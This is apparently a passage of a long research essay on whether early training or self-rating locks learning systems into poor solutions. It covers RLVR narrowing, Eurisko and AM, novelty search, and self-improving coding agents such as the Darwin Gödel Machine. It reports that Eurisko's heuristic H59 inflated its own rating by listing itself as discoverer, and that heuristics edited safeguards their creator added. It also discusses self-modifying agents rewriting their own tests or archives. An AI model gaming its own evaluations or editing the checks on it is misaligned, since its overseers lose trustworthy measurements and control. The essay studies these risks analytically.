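The only evidence the commenter broolucks offered in 2013 was personal experience that neural networks fall into a local minimum early and never get out. Many researchers thought the same at the time, but few still believe it of ordinary supervised training, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. Early events can still matter a great deal when a network's own behavior determines what it learns from next, as when engineers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason.

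### Why supervised training rarely gets trapped

A network's error depends on its weights, and a large network has billions of them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It can stall where the error surface is flat. A flat point is a local minimum only if the surface curves upward in every direction. If it curves up in some directions and down in others, the point is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, and some changes to the weights would still reduce the error.

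If each direction independently had an even chance of curving up or down, one flat place in four would be a local minimum in a network with two weights, and about one in a million in a network with 20. In real networks the directions aren't independent, and near the lowest possible error most of them curve upward, so large networks do have local minima. These tend to have low error, though, so ending up in one does little harm. Small networks get stuck in bad minima more easily, so broolucks may have been right about the networks an individual could train in 2013.

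Good solutions are also less isolated than they look. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work by three groups on vision networks that started from different random weights. The groups found curved paths between the finished networks along which the error stayed constant, so two solutions that seem separate may belong to one connected region of low error.

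### How early the final region is settled

Frankle and colleagues wanted to know when a network commits to the region where it will end up. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps and made two copies. They then finished training each copy with the images in a different random order and with different random alterations to them. This gave two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, which they blended in 30 different proportions:

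W = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

If two copies each have an error of 8 percent but the worst blend of them has an error of 60 percent, the barrier between them is 52 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues counted two copies as in the same region if the barrier was below 2 points.

When the networks were copied before any training, only the smallest, which reads handwritten digits, passed this test. For the others, the worst blends did no better than random guessing. But all the networks passed when copied slightly later.

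| Network | Images | When the final region is settled | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | Step 1,000 of 63,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 of 63,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain this result. To rule that out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split, and the barriers were the same as before. *Model Merging* (2026) still gives this as the standard account of how vision networks train.

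These networks are path dependent, since the region they end up in is set very early in training. But that region hardly affects how well they perform. Three ResNet-20 networks with different starting weights reached an average accuracy of 91.7 percent, with a spread of 0.1 points.

The early phase matters more when a network has little spare capacity. Frankle and colleagues removed about 83 percent of ResNet-20's weights and retrained the rest from their original starting values, which lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The reduced network matched the full one's accuracy when they instead restarted the remaining weights from values recorded early in training. Large networks may recover from a poor start partly because they have many more weights than they need.

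### What path dependence means for a trained model

In a 2022 post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, alignment researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger defined path dependence in machine learning as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. When path dependence is extremely high, the mechanisms a network learns first differ from run to run and later training never deletes them, so inspecting a model halfway through training would reveal most of what the final model will be like. When it is extremely low, every run ends with much the same model, and later mechanisms often replace earlier ones entirely.

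Hebbar and Hubinger left open which extreme is closer to the truth, but suggested measuring how well a half-trained model predicts the final one and how well one complete run predicts another. In Frankle and colleagues' networks, the answers depend on the property being predicted. Another complete run predicts a network's accuracy almost perfectly, but not the region it ends up in, which can be predicted from the half-trained network.

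Readers of the post offered evidence for both sides. One cited *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, which describes "ossification", where earlier training can leave a network worse at learning from new data than a fresh network. Another pointed out that induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern it has already seen in a text, appear suddenly and at about the same stage of training in models of many sizes. A third thought that only some training methods are path dependent, so designers can choose how much path dependence they want.

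One commenter expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from a model's influence on its own training data. A model that learns to predict the next word of a fixed collection of text has no such influence, because its predictions don't change the text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the model's choices determine which results it sees. Underestimates then last longer than overestimates, because the model collects no new evidence about options it avoids.

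### Networks that stop learning from new evidence

In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a problem of this kind in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Many learning agents store their experiences in a memory and train on them repeatedly. Early on, the memory holds little, so the network can fit too closely to a few unrepresentative experiences. In one experiment, Nikishin and colleagues deliberately trained an agent far too much on its first experiences, then let it continue normally. The agent still performed badly long afterward, yet a fresh network could learn the task from the data this agent had collected.

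Unlike a learner that avoids an option, this agent already had the evidence in its memory, but its network could no longer make good use of it, so more exploration would not have been enough. To fix this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the network to random values while keeping the memory. Performance drops after each reset, but the new layers then learn from everything in the memory and often end up better than the old ones.

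In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues found a related problem in supervised training when the task keeps changing. They gave networks long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of image categories after another. Standard networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did about as well as a linear model. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of the network's least-used units to random values.

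Both problems fit broolucks' argument better than local minima do, because early training harms the network's ability to correct itself later. They are not permanent, since partial resets repair much of the damage. But someone has to decide to reset the network. A self-improving AI that accepts only changes that help immediately would reject a reset like Nikishin and colleagues', because performance drops at first.

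### The penalty for leaving the starting model

A language model first learns to predict text. The resulting base model has some probability of writing any possible answer to a question. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model then writes several answers to a question, such as a math problem, and an automatic checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training makes the correct answers more likely.

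Engineers often add a penalty that keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π‖q)

where q is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average of ln(π(y)/q(y)) over the answers y that the model in training gives. It is large when the model often gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given.

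If the model always gives the same answer y, the penalty is β × ln(1/q(y)). The best policy usually keeps some variety, and a standard result gives its form:

π(y) is proportional to q(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward for y. Suppose a problem has one correct answer and β = 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the starting odds of the correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000.

| Starting probability of the correct answer | Reward minus penalty for always giving it | Its probability under the best policy |
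|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.93 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.54 | 99.6% |
| 1 in a million | −0.38 | 2.2% |

All three answers are equally correct, but the penalty makes always giving the last one score worse than leaving the model unchanged, which scores about 0. The penalty is a deliberate case of premise 3, because it lowers an option's score for being far from the starting point, whatever the option's quality. Like the penalty the agent never got back in the building, it changes which choice is best under the training objective.

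Unlike the lowered values that broolucks imagined, this penalty has a known size, and engineers can remove it or measure distance from a new starting model. If the first round of training reaches its best policy and a second round starts from the result, the answer's odds rise by another factor of 22,000, and its probability, which began at one in a million, reaches 99.8 percent.

### The dispute over new solutions

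Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try will probably fail the first time, but it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for large k shows roughly how many it can solve at all.

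Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

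Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, because it gave that reasoning a high probability. But that analysis used only two problems, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

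The KL penalty isn't the main cause of the narrowing either. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms without it, and all six left a large gap between what the trained model solved in one attempt and what the base model solved in 256. When they added a weak penalty (β = 0.001), pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell sharply, so the penalty may worsen the narrowing.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. They kept a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, and periodically reset that reference. They think the narrowing appears mainly in areas such as math, where base models have already had a lot of training, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere.

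In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models question by question, giving each model about 1,000 to 16,000 attempts per question. Four of the researchers, including Liu, also worked on ProRL. Of 3,404 questions, the starting model solved 2,563 and the second ProRL model solved 2,436, a gain of 48 questions and a loss of 175. Sampling luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain a ratio of more than three to one.

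The effect of ProRL training varied by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, it raised one-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, but the starting model and the ProRL-trained model both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL raised one-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40 percent and the ProRL-trained model only 30. On a few other puzzles, the ProRL-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

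These results contradict the strongest claims on both sides. The 48 gains mean that RLVR can make some problems solvable in practice, and most of them were outside math, as Liu and colleagues' view predicts. But losses outnumbered gains outside math too, by 113 to 39. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so a problem counts as "new" here if the starting model's chance of solving it was too small to show up in a few thousand tries.

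The losses were smaller in larger models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, failed to solve 23 of the roughly 2,500 questions its starting model could solve, and solved 16 that the starting model could not. The models also differ in how their developers trained them, so size may not be the reason.

### How rare solutions disappear

In the table of penalties, the best policy makes every correct answer more likely, even those that were rare before training, so training that reached this policy would lose no solutions. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that training loses solutions because the model has to learn from a few samples at a time.

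A typical training method makes eight attempts at a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the problem has no direct effect on the weights. For a model with a 1 in 100 chance of solving the problem on each attempt, this happens 92 percent of the time. Training on other problems keeps changing the same weights and making the model's answers less varied. If the chance of success per attempt drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 before training has reinforced the rare solution often enough, the chance of finding it in 256 attempts falls from 92 percent to about 2.5 percent.

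This process makes the rare solution less likely as a side effect, without any estimate of its value, so the mechanism differs from the one in premise 3. The result can still be hard to reverse, because training can reinforce only what the model produces, and the model rarely produces this solution. In Yue and colleagues' tests, raising the randomness of the trained model's answers to match the base model's did not close the gap.

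Zhou's proposed remedy is to selectively apply the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model. The base model first tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, training on that problem proceeds normally. Otherwise, the problem contributes only the penalty. Zhou reports that across three training runs this improved both success on a single attempt (pass@1) and success over many attempts. The penalty can therefore preserve rare solutions if engineers apply it to problems where the model has too little evidence to learn from.

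Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 math problems. The share of problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 to 64 percent, so most of the later training went to problems from which the model had little left to learn. On two harder test sets, the average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent between the fifth and twentieth passes, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

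They also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total can fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's answers grow more alike on problems it met during training and stay varied on unfamiliar ones, so the narrowing may be uneven within a single model.

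### Ways to widen the search again

Chen and colleagues found that changing the training schedule helped counter the narrowing, which suggests that it isn't an unavoidable result of learning from reward. When they updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. The model could learn from these failures because they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of comparing it with the group's average. Training then made the failed answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model hadn't tried. The robot in the dead end escaped in a similar way, by recording a worse value for the place where it stood.

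A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four test sets. The largest gain, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on a math competition, amounts to three problems because the competition has only 30. The method was also somewhat less reliable than a standard method on a set of olympiad problems, with a pass@1 of 37.1 percent compared with 39.6. Chen and colleagues tested only models of about this size and leave open whether the results hold for larger ones.

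Making more attempts per problem also helps. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. With 16 attempts per problem, its average math score rose from 61.69 to 62.08 and then fell to 62.02. With 512 attempts, the model began to improve again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, 512 attempts include at least one correct answer 99 percent of the time, while 16 attempts do so only 15 percent of the time.

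Training on outside information can teach a model solutions that it would hardly ever produce by itself. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, k. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used very little outside information in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just out of its reach in 256. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then returned to ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 points relative to the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by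 0.5.

A model may learn to solve new problems by becoming more reliable at skills it already has. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the chance of solving a long problem falls exponentially with the number of steps, because every step has to succeed. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model solves it about 12 percent of the time. Training that makes a model concentrate on familiar methods can therefore also help it solve some problems it almost never solved before, if those methods are the right ones.

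These experiments measure only what training does to a model, while broolucks' argument is also about how a running system chooses among plans. Language-model agents can explore too little at that stage too, by greedily taking whatever looks best so far. The experiments do show that training can lose good solutions while its main score keeps rising, so a self-improving AI that checked only its one-attempt accuracy would have no sign of the loss.

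## What has happened in programs that improve themselves

Eurisko, the program that won the naval tournament, rated its own heuristics and used the ratings to decide what to do next. It could also rewrite the heuristics, which makes it an early example of the kind of system broolucks had in mind. Some of its mistakes went away on their own, while others lasted until its creator, Douglas Lenat, intervened.

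### How Eurisko rated its ideas

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program in which every concept, whether a weapon, a mathematical operation or a heuristic, had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000. If several heuristics suited a task, Eurisko used the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal.

In Eurisko, the energy gun, a weapon in the naval game, had two ratings that both started at 500. One measured how useful the concept had been to the program's own reasoning. It fell to 400 after Eurisko looked for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found little. The other measured how useful the gun was on a ship. It fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because enough armor made a ship immune to energy guns and almost all ships soon had that much.

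The energy gun's low rating was fair as long as ships had armor, but Eurisko had designed the armored ships itself. The gun might have become useful again if Eurisko switched to unarmored ships, and a program that had stopped building energy guns would not have found out. Eurisko did make that switch for most of its fleet in the 1982 tournament, for which the organizers had changed the rules.

Eurisko kept its tasks on ranked lists. Before starting the top task, it checked whether the reasons for doing it still held and lowered the rating if they didn't. It didn't check the lower tasks, because Lenat assumed a task's rating would almost never rise while it waited. This saved time, but a task that had become more promising could stay near the bottom. As a partial remedy, Eurisko put a failed task back on the list together with new tasks that might make it possible. If those succeeded, it raised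 the failed task's priority.

A search that always takes the highest-ranked task next will never reach an undervalued task if higher-ranked ones keep arriving. Lenat had seen this happen in AM, a program he built in 1976 that looked for mathematical concepts using a fixed set of heuristics. When he ranked AM's tasks by how many reasons supported them, AM never worked on whole classes of tasks, such as checking the examples of a concept. These tasks had only one or two reasons each, so tasks with several poor reasons kept ranking above them.

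Two other experiments with AM support premise 2, that early narrowing follows the path already taken. AM normally discovered numbers by generalizing the concept of equality. When Lenat deleted equality, AM never rediscovered it or found another way to numbers, and it produced dull results about data structures. In the other experiment, he added the Cartesian product, which pairs every member of one set with every member of another, and AM discovered multiplication through it. AM then found multiplication again in other ways, rated it even higher than usual, and strayed from the subject much less for a long time. But these runs used only about an hour of computing time, and Lenat suspected that AM would recover from a missing concept if it ran longer.

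### How Eurisko left a local optimum

In the naval game, each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 values each, so a single ship had some 10^50 possible designs. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to calculate that the best fleet was about 20 huge ships. Most players designed similar fleets, and Lenat gave Eurisko one to start from.

Eurisko simulated battles between altered versions of the fleet and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships. Commenters in the 2013 thread remembered them as tiny, unarmored boats with one large weapon each, but Lenat describes most of the 1981 ships as slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. So the program moved far away from its starting point, an optimum that most humans had accepted and stayed at.

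Accidents helped Eurisko. One otherwise terrible fleet included a small, fast lifeboat that the enemy couldn't hit, so the fleet could never completely lose. Eurisko made this into a rule and included one such ship in its final fleet. When design A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, it kept all three with somewhat lower ratings and tried a very different design next. A system that recognizes signs of a local optimum can therefore search farther away without knowing where the better option is.

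However, Lenat helped Eurisko a lot. About every 12 hours of machine time, he looked through its work, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win. Some of the errors he removed would have wasted enormous amounts of time before Eurisko corrected them itself. The tournament is good evidence that a program can leave a local optimum with human supervision, but much weaker evidence that it would do so alone.

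### The heuristic that raised its own rating

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing to earn that rating. After watching it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

Learning by trial normally corrects an overestimate, because the learner keeps using the overrated option and sees how it performs. H59 prevented this correction by changing the record of its own performance. More experience only kept its rating high, since each good conjecture seemed to be more evidence in its favor. So a self-improving system can also keep an early favorite by overrating it, a possibility that broolucks' premises do not include.

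Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could edit any safeguard he added to the code. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. Eurisko removed another faulty heuristic without this protection. That heuristic was to delete all heuristics that Eurisko had created, and it was itself one of the first deleted.

Eurisko also had a way to avoid the learning trap, in which a learner draws too broad a lesson from one bad experience and never tests that lesson. It once loosened a heuristic by mistakenly replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the change, including one against ever changing the main connective in any part of a concept. Most of these rules were too broad. But Eurisko followed each rule only some of the time and recorded how well it did, and in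 the end it kept the narrow rule about "and" and "or" and a variant of one other. If a program obeys a ban nine times out of ten, it has an 88 percent chance of breaking it at least once in 20 occasions, and so of learning whether the ban is good.

### Why it stopped making progress

AM and Eurisko stopped improving short of general intelligence. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it discovered. They also emphasize representation, the form in which a program stores its concepts.

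AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language with roots in mathematics. Small changes to these programs often produced meaningful concepts. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a more general idea worth exploring. But as AM built new concepts from old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to code that long rarely produce anything useful.

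Eurisko's heuristics were long pieces of code, so its first attempts to modify them usually failed. Lenat divided them into small, labeled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to find good heuristics. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of these was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that mathematicians might have left little for such simple methods to find there, or that the program might have stored its mathematics too rigidly.

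*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) offers a related explanation, based partly on rebuilding the two programs. A discovery program halts unless it can use its new concepts to make further discoveries. AM discovered numbers with a heuristic that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, so that lists of equal length became identical. The heuristic could recognize only a few simple kinds of change to a list, and the lists of identical symbols had no structure left for it to work on, so AM used it only once.

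In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) gave another reason. He argued that we learn mostly at the edge of what we already know, and estimated that Eurisko knew about 10^4 things while a six-year-old knows 10^9.

All these explanations differ from the one in premise 3. AM and Eurisko may have undervalued some good options, but according to these explanations, the problem was their inability to produce good options. Better ratings would not have helped much, because the programs could not rate ideas they never had. It is hard to tell which explanation matters most. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed.

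### When a better score leads away from the goal

Even accurate measurements can misdirect a search. Suppose we evolve programs to drive a robot through a maze. We run each program for a minute, measure how far the robot ends up from the exit, and make altered copies of the programs that got closest. One program leaves the robot in a dead end 1 meter from the exit, with a wall in between. Another leaves it 12 meters away, but in the corridor that leads to the exit. The first program scores better, so we copy it, and its descendants will end up in the same dead end.

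Researchers call this deception. The distances are correct, but they are a poor guide to which programs can lead to a solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that rewarding progress toward an objective may prevent a search from reaching it. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards programs for behaving differently from earlier ones. In our maze, if many robots have already stopped in the dead end, another one there receives almost no reward. The robot in the corridor receives a large reward because it stopped far from the others.

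Thousands of different programs drive the robot into the same wall, and novelty search treats them as nearly the same behavior. Once it has tried the simple behaviors, only more complicated ones are new, and one of them may solve the maze. In Lehman and Stanley's tests on maze navigation and two-legged walking, novelty search did significantly better than a search guided by the objective.

The result shows that a low score isn't a good reason to discard an option if the option could lead somewhere new. But novelty search still needs someone to decide which differences count. For a robot in a maze, the place where it stops is a sensible measure of difference. A program that rewrites its own code can change in endless useless ways, such as by renaming its variables, and rewarding all of them would waste most of the search. A search can also keep its options varied without giving up the objective,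 by splitting it into several parts and favoring different parts at different times.

Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009), in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, tried to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes. At first, it is easier to raise a network's score without giving it the ability to learn, so evolution tends to produce networks that do well without learning. This form of deception may also affect a self-improving program that chooses changes by how much they immediately raise its score. A change that makes the program better at finding later improvements may not raise the score at first, and may even lower it.

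### Keeping an archive of earlier versions

Current self-improving programs are usually agents built around a large language model. The model proposes changes, and the surrounding code gives it tools, instructions and a way to check its work. These programs rely on tests rather than the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) uses its best-scoring version so far to write the next one. If a promising change lowers the score at first, SICA is unlikely to build on it.

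The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI introduced it in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it started with one simple agent that used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could only run commands and edit files.

1. It selects agents from the archive to be parents.
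2. Each parent modifies its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. It tests the new agents, adds those that qualify to the archive and discards the others.

The archive grows into a family tree, and any agent in it can become a parent again. A version that looks bad now stays available, as it would in A*, whereas a beam search may drop it. The process can't return to agents it has discarded, so its search is still somewhat restricted.

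How much the archive helps depends on how often old versions are picked as parents. Suppose a process picks one parent at random each round and adds one new version to the archive. One version in the archive has a mediocre score, but 1 in 20 of its children would be a breakthrough. As the archive grows from about 10 versions to 1,000, there is a 99 percent chance that the process picks this version at least once. But it will pick it fewer than five times on average, and the chance that it still hasn't found the breakthrough is about 80 percent. Because the archive keeps the version, the breakthrough is delayed rather than permanently lost, but the delay may be longer than anyone is willing to fund. Favoring versions with high scores would make this delay longer, although it would shorten the delay for some other versions.

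The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot modify its own archive or its rule for selecting parents. Its creators left this for future work, but the restriction also helps protect exploration. An agent that is too sure of its estimates might delete a rule that forces it to explore, as in the example of the realistic agent. Here, an agent can rewrite its own tools but not the process that gives other agents in the archive another chance to be selected.

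The archive is only as varied as the changes its agents propose. Agents in distant branches may have very different code, but if they all use the same language model, they share its tendencies. If the model almost never produces a certain kind of change, a thousand branches may not contain one example of it. Training can make a model's answers less varied, and an archive of agent code does not reverse that. These programs therefore mostly test whether the code around a model gets stuck, while broolucks was thinking of a system that could change all of itself.

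People also choose the tests, and that choice can matter a great deal, as it did when Eurisko played a naval game. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This worked very well under the game's rules but would be useless for a real navy. A coding agent can likewise escape every local optimum of its benchmark and still fail to do what its users wanted.

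### Judging a version by its descendants

If a version's own score is a poor guide to what it can become, a program could judge it by its descendants instead. Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piekos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, took this approach in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They use the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. To estimate an agent's potential for self-improvement, they combine the performance of its whole clade into a measure called clade-level metaproductivity.

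Suppose version A scores 50 and its three children score 48, 49 and 50. Version B scores only 45, but its children score 51, 55 and 59. A program that selects by the parent's own score would choose A, while one that selects by the children's average score would choose B, by 55 to 49. Using the children's average can therefore favor changes that bring most of their benefit through later improvements, the kind Risi and colleagues found evolution neglects.

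According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang, Piekos and colleagues proved that under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real program has to estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far, so an early estimate can still be wrong, now about a whole family of versions. If 1 in 5 of B's possible children would be excellent and the rest poor, its first three children will all be poor about half the time. The program may then stop producing children from B, and B's estimate will stay low for lack of new evidence. The measure reduces one kind of undervaluation, but someone still has to decide how many children a new version should have before the program can abandon it.

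### Programs that edit their method of improvement

A next step is to let a program improve how it makes improvements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running and is designed to search the whole space of possible agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine in this direction. Its system has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies agents and creates new ones. Both belong to a single program that can edit itself, so the meta agent can rewrite its own methods. The design is also meant to work on tasks other than coding.

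The case for letting an agent rewrite its own method of improvement is that a fixed method can limit what gets improved. If the method only adds new tools, for example, it will never change how the agent plans, no matter how many rounds it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier systems, whose agents could not rewrite their improvement methods, and credits Gödel Agent and Hyperagents with performance gains across several domains.

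Lenat left Eurisko's control code open to modification so that the program could improve it, but every attempt "resulted in bugs". He blamed this partly on the program's poor grasp of programming, which is much less of a problem for modern language models. The heuristic H59, however, succeeded by exploiting the rating system, and a better programmer might do that more skillfully.

Lock-in depends on which parts the program can edit. If people keep the tests and the archive outside the program, a bad change to the meta agent spoils one branch, and other branches can continue without it. If the program can also edit its tests or delete its archive, one early mistake could affect everything later. Gains in several domains show that an editable method can work, but they don't show that a program would recover from a bad early change to that method.

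### How to tell whether a search has narrowed

A rising score doesn't show whether an early estimate has done lasting harm, because a program can keep improving while heading toward a worse result than it could have reached. Lenat's experiments with AM suggest a better test. Researchers could run many copies of a self-improving program from the same start, give half of them a misleadingly low score for one good early version, and later correct the score. If the two groups end up equally good, the early estimate did no lasting harm, but if the misled group stays behind even with much more computing time, the effect of the estimate is locked in.

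This is feasible for small coding agents, but much harder when AI systems help choose research projects, because a laboratory can't easily repeat a year of research with different early results. It could, however, try a random sample of the projects its AI systems rank low and see how many succeed. If 1 in 10 of those projects were good, trying 29 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. When Eurisko worked on three-dimensional computer chips, about 1 in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. If good projects were that rare, the laboratory would need to try roughly 1,500 for the same chance.

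## Whether a more capable agent would notice and correct the error

Eurisko relied on Lenat, who was far more intelligent than the program, to delete some of its worst ideas. Yudkowsky's objection is about the opposite case, in which an AI becomes smarter than the humans who can see its error and then corrects it. To do this, the AI only has to be at least as good as we are at finding its mistakes.

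### An agent whose mistakes we can't predict

Yudkowsky made the idea more precise in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He calls an agent efficient relative to us if we can't systematically predict any real error in its beliefs or plans.

Nobody expects a superintelligence to know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if we could predict that its estimate would be 10 percent too high, it could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate itself. The same applies to plans. Suppose someone claims that an AI that wants paperclips would follow plan X and make a million of them, and we can think of a plan Y that would make two million. We should conclude that the AI won't follow X, unless X is better or Y is worse than we thought. We can't conclude that it will follow Y, because it may know an even better plan.

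Chess programs are already efficient relative to most people, who can't predict any bias in their moves. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* advises that when a strong program makes a move that looks bad, we should conclude that it has seen something we missed, not that it is biased toward moves of that kind. The agent broolucks described favors its own mountain because it started there. We could predict that bias, so an efficient agent can't have it.

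However, the definition doesn't specify when an AI becomes efficient. A system with a mistake we can see is not efficient relative to us, however capable it is otherwise. According to Arbital, no known agent's plans are efficient relative to all humans outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. One commenter on the page objected that most discussions are about systems smarter than humans in some ways, and that such systems matter well before they are smarter in every way. A reply defending the page granted that efficiency is a very strong assumption, but called it extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power.

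Another commenter offered a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter assumed that it would correct any bias it knew it had, and that it would be better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. Under these assumptions, if humans could predict one of its errors, it could too, and would already have corrected it.

However, broolucks denied the first of these assumptions, suggesting that an AI might know it was stuck and not care. The proof also skips a step, because an AI that is able to predict an error might never spend the effort to do so. To correct an error, the AI has to be able to notice it, consider it worth checking, and act on what it finds, and it could fail at any of these steps.

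### How reasoning crosses gaps

The learners that showed the hot stove effect could learn about an option only by trying it. An agent that can reason has another source of evidence. The climber might see that the river is wide and icy even in August and infer that it comes from a high snowfield on the far side. She could then correct the 400 on her map without crossing.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the wheel. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. Half a wheel is rarely useful, so small improvements almost never lead to a whole one.

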